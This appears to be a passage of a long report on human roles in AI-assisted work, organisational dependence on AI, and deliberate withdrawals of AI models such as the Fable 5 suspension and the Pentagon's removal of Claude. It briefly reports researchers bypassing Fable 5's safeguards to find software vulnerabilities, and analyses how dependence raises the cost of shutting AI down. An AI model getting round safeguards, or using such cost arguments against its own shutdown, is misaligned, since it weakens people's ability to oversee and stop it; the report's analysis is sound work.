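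*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes a person working with a far stronger engine as an "asymmetric error channel", because the person has few chances to improve a move and many to spoil one. The paper argues that people can still add value by choosing, configuring and tuning the engines. It cites a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, who found that traditional chess ability predicted results less well once strong engines entered the game, while skill with the engines began to matter. That is a fair description of the freestyle years, but the program that chooses between engines suggests that machines can do some of this work too.

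A weaker partner may still have strengths that nobody can identify. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) simulated a team of two chess programs: Leela, a superhuman engine that learned by playing against itself, and Maia, which was trained to imitate human moves. In principle the team could gain a lot from combining them, because Maia was sometimes the better guide. However, an expert could identify only a small part of these relative advantages, and greater expertise soon stopped helping.

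### Experiments on people working with AI

The difficulty of knowing whom to trust also appears well beyond chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but scored 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

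The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI produced a team better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the same kind of participants used the same interface, with an AI that was right 73% of the time, on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
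|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places. If so, people lose the ability to correct a machine at about the point where it starts to outperform them, even if they still have some knowledge the machine lacks.

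On creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, teams scored 0.19 higher than the better partner alone, while on decisions they scored 0.27 lower. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the creative gain by itself was not. Teams may have done better on creative tasks because these are easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance.

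Those experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered only generative AI, using an almost entirely new set of studies, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the result doesn't show that teams are getting worse, but they still did worse than the better partner after several years of better models and more practice.

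The new analysis also suggests that people might add more when they and AI handle different subtasks. Teams that divided the work this way did better, but this is a correlation across very varied experiments, and those teams may have differed in other ways. Working alone, people and AI now performed about equally well on creative tasks, but AI was clearly ahead on decisions. The three researchers divided the work on the study similarly. They set the protocol and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, while AI agents searched the literature, screened the papers and extracted the numbers.

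*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a more hopeful reading of the 2024 result. It re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. It also found tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. A radiologist who later sees the biopsy results can learn which of the software's warnings to ignore, but a participant in a one-hour experiment usually has no such chance to learn.

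I would expect feedback to help most in stable jobs where the truth comes out quickly.

If a hospital replaced its software every few months, its radiologists would have to start learning again each time. The feedback they learn from could also train the AI, in which case their advantage would last only until the next version.

All these studies leave out tasks that either the person or the AI could not do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded such tasks because their 2024 analysis included only experiments that measured the person and the AI separately. Yet these tasks are the usual work of a socio-technical system. The experiments provide good evidence about a second opinion on an X-ray, but little evidence about a hospital, where software cannot yet take the X-ray, calm the patient and set the bone.

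### How much of AI research people still do

AI companies are a demanding test of whether people remain a working part of the system, because they have the newest models and strong incentives to use them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect figures for Anthropic in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

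At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers there increasingly supervise teams of agents instead of prompting a model for each piece of code.

The share of code written by AI mostly measures who does the typing. An engineer can plan a change in detail and correct the AI twice without writing any of the code. Anthropic's supervision figures come closer to measuring how much the work depends on people.

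Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but the remaining 74% probably includes the harder work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the building of a leading model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research. Research depends on judging which ideas are worth trying, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already predict better than experts, in some situations, which research ideas will work and which next steps are worthwhile. This weakens the case for expecting people to keep the research for longer than the engineering.

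For now, people improve the results of much of this work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

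Anthropic's supervision figures don't measure how much of the remaining human work is necessary in this sense. An engineer may review a change because the AI often makes mistakes, or because company policy requires it. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credits the recent leap in the company's models to AI's help in improving its successors. But he said Google would keep human oversight of the process, for fear of losing control as the systems become more capable.

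### Which reasons for keeping people would last

Organisations keep people because they improve the result, because laws or customers require them, or because they hold authority or physical access that the machine lacks. Better machines affect each of these reasons differently. Edwards overruled an engine because he could find a better move, and that reason disappeared when the engines improved. Kavukcuoglu's reason would still apply if the AI's code were flawless.

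People's contribution to quality is the most at risk as machines improve. It disappears task by task, and people may keep intervening after they have stopped helping, as they did with the hotel reviews. Their role in deciding what counts as a good result should last longest. If a patient prefers six months at home to nine in hospital, a more skilful machine cannot show that the patient is wrong. Stating that preference takes a few minutes, a trivial fraction of the thinking in de Garis's sense, but the right treatment depends on it, so the patient remains part of the system even though the doctor may not.

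If the law requires a nurse to confirm every triage decision, that requirement applies however accurate the software becomes. But if the software is more accurate alone, the rule makes decisions worse. Requiring people to judge the hotel reviews would have lowered accuracy by four percentage points, and the loss from such rules may grow as the AI improves. Hospitals would then have more reason to lobby against the rule, or to let the nurse click "confirm" without looking, and competition could add to that pressure.

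Ordinary chess shows that the first of de Garis's two routes, holding the machine back, can work. Tournaments ban engines during play, and people still watch because they want to see a contest between people. The ban works because nobody is harmed when a grandmaster misses the best move. Customers may similarly insist on a human musician or priest, but they are less likely to insist on a human radiologist once they believe that the software misses fewer tumours.

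An AI system may still need people for their physical access to hardware, even if it is more intelligent than they are. An AI that designs better chips than any engineer still needs someone to replace a failed power supply until robots can do it. Much better software alone wouldn't remove this need, but sufficiently good robots would.

Gains in AI capability don't automatically remove people's authority, because authority is not a skill. A laboratory's directors can keep the right to refuse a new training run even if the AI plans every run better than they could. They would lose that right only if they gave it away or if someone or something took it. Using the right well is harder than keeping it. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. Directors in that position could still stop a run, but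 they would need someone else, perhaps another AI, to tell them when they should.

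## How do organisations come to depend on an AI system?

Organisations usually come to depend on an AI system through small decisions that each seem sensible at the time. For a hospital group, AI triage software is a convenience in its first month. If the directors cancelled it, the nurses would go back to ranking patients themselves. Five years later, cancelling it might close an emergency department for days, even though nobody decided to make the software permanent.

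### How a convenience becomes a necessity

When a hospital adopts triage software, nurses might at first rank patients as they always did and use the software for a second opinion. Once the nurses trust it, managers have little reason to pay for two rankings. They might redesign the intake form to suit the software, get rid of the whiteboard where nurses tracked the queue, and schedule fewer nurses because triage takes less time. To remove the software, the hospital would then have to reverse these changes too.

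Meanwhile, other programs start sending requests to the AI automatically. The pharmacy's ordering program already relies on the AI's notes, and a billing program might follow. The people who build these connections don't have to tell the directors, who may then not know what a shutdown would break. Cursor, a popular coding tool, uses models from several AI companies. When Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok failed on the same morning in September 2026, Cursor had problems too, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. A programmer who has never bought anything from Anthropic could therefore lose a morning's work to a fault there.

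The better an AI system works, the fewer people an organisation needs who can do the work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 participants. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload fell by 44%. A screening programme could spend the saved time on other patients, but if it cut its reading staff by 44% instead, returning to the old method would require about 79% more reading time than the remaining staff could supply, and radiologists take years to train.

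Some services have no older method to go back to. Sánchez also describes a trial of software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking the images on the spot. A clinic with no eye specialist might use such software to start offering the test. If it lost the software, it would have to stop testing or send every patient elsewhere.

Certification can then tie an organisation to one version. Suppose a regulator has approved version 4 of the triage software for use with the group's equipment. Moving to a competitor's model, or even to version 5, could mean new tests, paperwork and retraining, so the group keeps paying for version 4. Such rules make quick replacement harder, but they also guard against poor substitutes. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it.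 It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that adopted a substitute without testing it could easily end up with one that performs as badly.

Competition also makes it hard for an organisation to give up AI while its rivals keep using it. If rival law firms use AI to review a contract in a day, clients will not pay for a week of a junior lawyer's time. Once every firm has the AI, it may give none of them an advantage, yet any firm that dropped it would lose its clients. Each firm would lose much less business if they all gave it up together.

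### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge gave the best-known account of why societies find themselves in this position in *The social control of technology* (1980). He argued that people cannot predict a technology's social effects while it is new and easy to change. By the time they discover the bad effects, the technology is often so much part of economic and social life that "its control is extremely difficult" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). In one of his examples, manufacturers and governments in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but could not have foreseen the air pollution that cars would cause.

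The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects usually become evident only as people deploy it, expand its use and embed it in social and economic processes. A hospital, for example, can learn how AI triage affects its nurses over five years only by using it for that long. Both halves of the dilemma therefore have the same cause, because the steps that reveal a technology's effects also make it hard to remove.

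Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse or correct later. For a hospital, that could mean keeping the whiteboard and running one shift a month without the software. This costs money every month and has no visible benefit unless the software fails, so it is an obvious target for cuts when budgets are tight.

The dilemma is less absolute than it sounds, because people sometimes do foresee an effect. In 2019, before any study had measured such a loss, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned that doctors who used AI to examine the bowel might lose skill. But nobody could know in advance whether they would, or how large the loss would be.

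AI also differs from cars because it keeps changing after people come to rely on it. Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time evidence about one version arrives, hospitals may already be using another. Changing models twice a year does keep an organisation practised at switching between them, though not at working without one.

### The cost of stopping

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates how dependence affects the decision to switch an AI off:

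cost of stopping = daily value of the service × share no fallback covers × days to replace it

Suppose an AI service is worth $10 million a day to its users, fallbacks cover 60% of that value, and a replacement would take 90 days. Stopping the service would cost $4 million a day, or $360 million in total. If engineers then find a flaw that might cause $20 billion of harm, stopping is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above 1.8%, because the expected harm then exceeds $360 million.

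| | Shallow dependence | Deep dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily value | $10 million | $10 million |
| Share no fallback covers | 40% | 90% |
| Days to replace | 90 | 365 |
| Cost of stopping | $360 million | $3.3 billion |
| Probability of harm that justifies stopping | 1.8% | 16% |

The AI is equally useful and equally dangerous in both columns, but with deep dependence the danger has to be about nine times as likely before stopping makes sense. Losing skilled staff raises the uncovered share, while certification and connections to other software increase the number of days. The table also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a 2% risk would justify stopping, but nobody can tell it from a 0.2% risk. By the time people can estimate the risk better, a 10% risk is no longer enough to justify stopping.

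The calculation treats society as a single decision-maker, but the people who would pay for stopping are often not the people at risk. Suppose a company would bear the whole $360 million cost of stopping but would be liable for only $1 billion of the $20 billion in harm. Stopping would then be worthwhile for the company only if the probability of disaster were above 36%. With deep dependence, stopping would cost the company more than the disaster would, so it would not stop even if the harm were certain. A government with emergency powers could take everyone's losses into account, including those of patients who would go untreated during the shutdown.

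The formula also assumes that stopping removes all of the danger. If competitors keep running the same flawed model, one company's shutdown may prevent only half of the expected harm, in which case both probabilities in the table double. The formula overestimates the harm a shutdown causes if the fallback improves in the meantime. If the uncovered share falls steadily to zero over the 90 days, the shutdown does half as much harm. But the formula underestimates the harm from long shutdowns of services that people can postpone only briefly. A hospital can put off routine operations for a day with little harm, but a year's delay would do far more than 365 times as much.

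### Do people lose the skill to work without AI?

The uncovered share depends partly on whether people can still do the work. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

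In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

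The detection rate fell by a fifth in three months, which would be alarming if AI were the only cause, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may therefore have seen different patients or been more hurried. The two centres with the best rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

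When the doctors in the study used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was better than their 22.4% without it in the same months, but no better than their 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. If doctors in a trial search less carefully when they don't have the AI, the comparison makes it look more useful than it is.

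A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, while they used it and after they removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Their odds of finding one were 7% lower after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller one is still possible.

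The results could differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would fit the Polish researchers' explanation that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may look less carefully in the meantime, but keep their skills. If so, hospitals could withdraw the AI in a planned way without much lasting harm. A sudden failure would be more worrying, because it would happen while doctors still expected help.

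In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a loss of unaided skill is not necessarily bad, and call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may focus more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do next. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Those records would also show how well a hospital could manage without the AI. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

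Doctors who train with AI from the start may be a harder case, because they may never acquire the skill. In the same correspondence, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees could learn to look for the software's markings instead of for polyps. The little evidence so far is more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. In Norway, the seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, and their performance afterwards was not clearly different from before. These doctors were not beginners, as they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

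### What stops when the machines stop

Outages remove a computer system without warning, so they show what depends on it more directly than a survey can. The largest recent example was in cloud computing, the rented servers on which many websites and AI services run. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud business disrupted thousands of sites and apps for 15 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. Users reported trouble with banks and airlines as well as Snapchat and Disney+, according to Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite*. The German broadcaster DW called it the most significant internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which crippled computer systems in hospitals, banks and airports.

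The problem began with a small fault in which, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a database service called DynamoDB lost the address records that other systems used to find it. The fault spread because many of Amazon's own systems depended on DynamoDB. Engineers traced it within an hour but had to correct it by hand. The Register, a technology news site, claimed that recovery took so long partly because staff who knew the systems well had left. If so, the company had lost some of the expertise it needed when automation failed. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies, although they were not always up to date.

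On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about 90 minutes and recovered over the next few hours. Single outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists Claude's website, its coding tool and the interface that other programs use among the services affected. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, failed along with ChatGPT.

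Companies often plan to use one AI provider as a fallback for another. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommended such plans in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. But the providers may share a weak point. Grok failed because of an outage at a computing centre in Memphis, and its owner apologised to "compute partners" that were also affected. Anthropic rents a whole data centre from the same owner. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for Claude's failure, and nobody has confirmed that the two failures were connected. If they were, a company that kept Grok in reserve for Claude would have lost both.

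A fallback can also fail because too many people turn to it. Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, although OpenAI blamed a routing error. Claude also had an outage during a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, and Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that an influx of new users may have contributed. Each company may reasonably assume it could switch providers within a day, but they couldn't all switch on the same day. In the invented example, an uncovered share of 40% for one company might be 80% if every company stopped at once.

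### Where dependence is still shallow

The AI outage mainly stopped chatbots and coding tools, while the cloud outage also reached banks and airlines. This suggests that essential services relied less on the big AI companies' models in September 2026 than on Amazon's cloud a year earlier. The comparison is rough, because the AI outage was much shorter and some companies may not have disclosed disruptions. But customers do tolerate a good deal of interruption. Notebookcheck, a technology site, counted about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and about 13 for Claude in the 90 days to early September, so they were available about 99.6% and 99.4% of the time. That is acceptable for drafting e-mails but not for running a ventilator.

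The number of organisations that use AI is a poor guide to how much they depend on it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists finance and healthcare among the industries that AI is transforming. Such a list covers both AI that drafts a bank's e-mails and AI that checks its payments for fraud, but only the first would be easy for the bank to give up. Similarly, a grid operator that uses AI to forecast tomorrow's demand could return to an older forecast and keep more power stations in reserve. If AI adjusted thousands of batteries second by second, however, the control room staff could not take over by hand. In government, the Pentagon's removal of Claude is a more direct test of dependence than any count of users.

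Dependence on AI looks shallow in colonoscopy so far. The doctor still holds the instrument, and when the Norwegian clinics removed the software, the experienced doctors lost little because it had not measurably helped them. Dependence also seemed shallow for diagnosis from a written case, in the one randomised trial that Sánchez found. Doctors with access to GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors were not getting much out of it. If they learn to use such models well, their results will improve, but will also drop further when the model is unavailable.

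Dependence is probably deeper where AI already does a large share of the work. A breast-screening programme that had cut its staff to match the Swedish trial's lower workload could not immediately go back to checking every mammogram by the old method. AI writes most of Anthropic's code. The company's engineers could presumably still write code themselves, but far more slowly, and they would have to maintain a lot of code that none of them had written.

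## What happened when AI models in use were withdrawn?

Unlike an outage, which is an accident that everyone involved wants fixed, a deliberate withdrawal tests whether anyone has the authority to stop an AI that people are using, and the will to keep it stopped. There were three deliberate withdrawals between August 2025 and October 2026. The US government made Anthropic switch off its two newest models in one evening. The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from its own systems. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT, put it back within days after users protested, and retired it six months later.

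### One evening in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access so they can defend their software. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

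Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. It did not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

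Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied at 9:58 pm. A minute later, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in an error, while new ones opened with Opus 4.8 or the user's usual model.

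Fable 5 could therefore be stopped, because the government had the authority and Anthropic had the means. The authority mattered because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 from the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The legal order took effect the same evening.

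The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic could shut them out only by shutting out Americans too. The order's scope was also unclear. Techzine reported that it did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview, an earlier version that some Glasswing members were using. Some of them kept it, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* describes the company as in effect deciding case by case. American security firms kept their access, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join, learned that it could not have access. South Korea's government and companies also had to halt their participation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. The AI was easy to withdraw from these organisations, but a foreign government and a foreign company controlled that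 decision.

Stopping the models may not have removed much danger. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, anyone looking for those flaws could have switched to another model as easily as the programmers did.

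The government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8 instead.

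### What users lost in 19 days

By 14 June, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google had signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that people defending software needed the best models to find and fix its flaws. That is plausible, since companies had been using Mythos for this. But the letter was a forecast written two days into the suspension, so it doesn't show whether any attack succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos 5.

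Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence for the United States, also lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous sources, one of whom thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Many ordinary customers had paid to upgrade their accounts for Fable 5. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* describes their efforts to get refunds, which were more successful in the European Union because consumers there have 14 days to cancel.

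The best evidence on ordinary work comes from programmers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment, because everyone lost the model at once whether or not they wanted to. Hua followed 297 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped with a change, so Hua could track which models the developers used. Fable 5 appeared in 82.3% of the group's pull requests (proposed code changes) while it was available and 0.9% during the suspension, when 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

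Hua then measured the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. In simplified form, the calculation was:

effect of having Fable 5 = average merge rate in the two periods with it − merge rate during the suspension

Hua adjusted these rates for differences between developers and for anything that affected both groups on the same day. The effect was 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so losing Fable 5 may have made no difference, and a large loss is unlikely. In one of the alternative calculations, which counted all pull requests and weighted developers equally, the effect was 3.6 points and statistically significant. The Fable 5 users did not slow down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, although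 Hua had no reliable control group for these counts.

Merged pull requests are a crude measure of useful work. In a sample Hua examined, programmers merged 95% of their own requests, usually without anyone else's approval. Before Fable 5 came out, the group was already merging 92.7% of its requests within a week, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. The data also wouldn't show whether a programmer kept up the same output by working longer evenings.

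But the result fits what happened when developers changed models voluntarily. Across five upgrades to newer Claude models, involving 1,208 developers, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to +0.2). Hua suspects that the older model could already do most of the tasks developers give to AI. If so, the people who lost most in June would have been those working at the limit of what AI can do, such as the security researchers, and the GitHub data do not measure their work.

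After Fable 5 returned, it appeared in only 26.9% of the same developers' pull requests. They may have learned to work without it, but the terms of use had also changed. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and then had to pay extra, and Anthropic admitted that the new filter flagged harmless coding requests more often. Curiosity about a new release probably also explained some of the early enthusiasm.

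The suspension came after only three days of general use, too little time for any company to cut staff, rewrite its procedures or obtain certification for Fable 5. Hua's study is good evidence that programmers could give up a new model when its predecessor was still available, but it can't show how they would have managed after five years of use.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US government and military had used Anthropic's tools since 2024, and the company's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Military Times, the armed forces used AI to choose targets, plan operations, handle classified material and analyse information, and many of their programmers used Claude to write code.

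Anthropic wanted its contract to limit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and it designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

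A Pentagon memo dated 6 March 2026 gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using them on Pentagon work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions. Exemptions would cover critical activities directly supporting national security operations where "no viable alternative exists", and applicants had to submit a plan for managing the risk.

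The memo described Anthropic's AI as an unacceptable risk, but the department had good reason to allow its use for six more months. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for dropping Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military was using Claude in the war. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting through intelligence reports and summarising them. No other company's model was running on the classified systems at the time. A second company, xAI, had won approval for classified settings only that week, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), and approval is only the first step in deploying a model.

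Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, predicted minimal disruption. But Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

Much of the difficulty came from what people had built around the model. Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir, helps military analysts sort intelligence and identify targets. Two people familiar with it told Reuters that it relied on many prompts and automated sequences of tasks built with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would therefore have to connect Maven to a different model and rebuild parts of the platform. On a smaller scale, Pentagon developers who changed models would lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

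One Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to automate their work. The chief information officer of a federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others complied because they feared for their careers. An official said that staff were now doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel.

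Some small companies moved much faster. Within days of the ban, ten start-ups funded by one investment firm, J2 Ventures, had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They had a strong incentive to act quickly because they depended on defence contracts and could not risk interpreting the rules loosely.

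By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). On 10 September, eight days after the memo's deadline, Michael put the figure at about 90% (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was talking about classified systems, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. He also claimed that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

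The Pentagon confirmed on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about a month late. Several people told the BBC that it had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. The BBC's sources also said Claude was part of Maven, where it helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that this deep integration had made it harder to remove Claude quickly.

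These accounts are hard to reconcile with Michael's. Maven might have switched early while other offices kept Claude, or some parts of Maven might have kept it after the main switch. TVN24's summary doesn't make clear when Claude left Maven, and the people who spoke anonymously about classified work may each have known only part of what happened. Either way, the department missed its own deadline to stop using Claude.

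Seven months was much less than Saunders's 12 to 18 months. Contractors had reasons to exaggerate the difficulty. Several liked Claude and hoped to keep it, and Saunders had helped the military adopt chatbots. The department put great effort into the change and signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI during it. An organisation with less money or fewer willing suppliers would probably have taken longer.

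Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the military works worse without Claude. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok far faster, though one contractor had told Reuters that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Staff could not build agents there or connect the AI to their inboxes, restrictions that would have slowed Claude down too.

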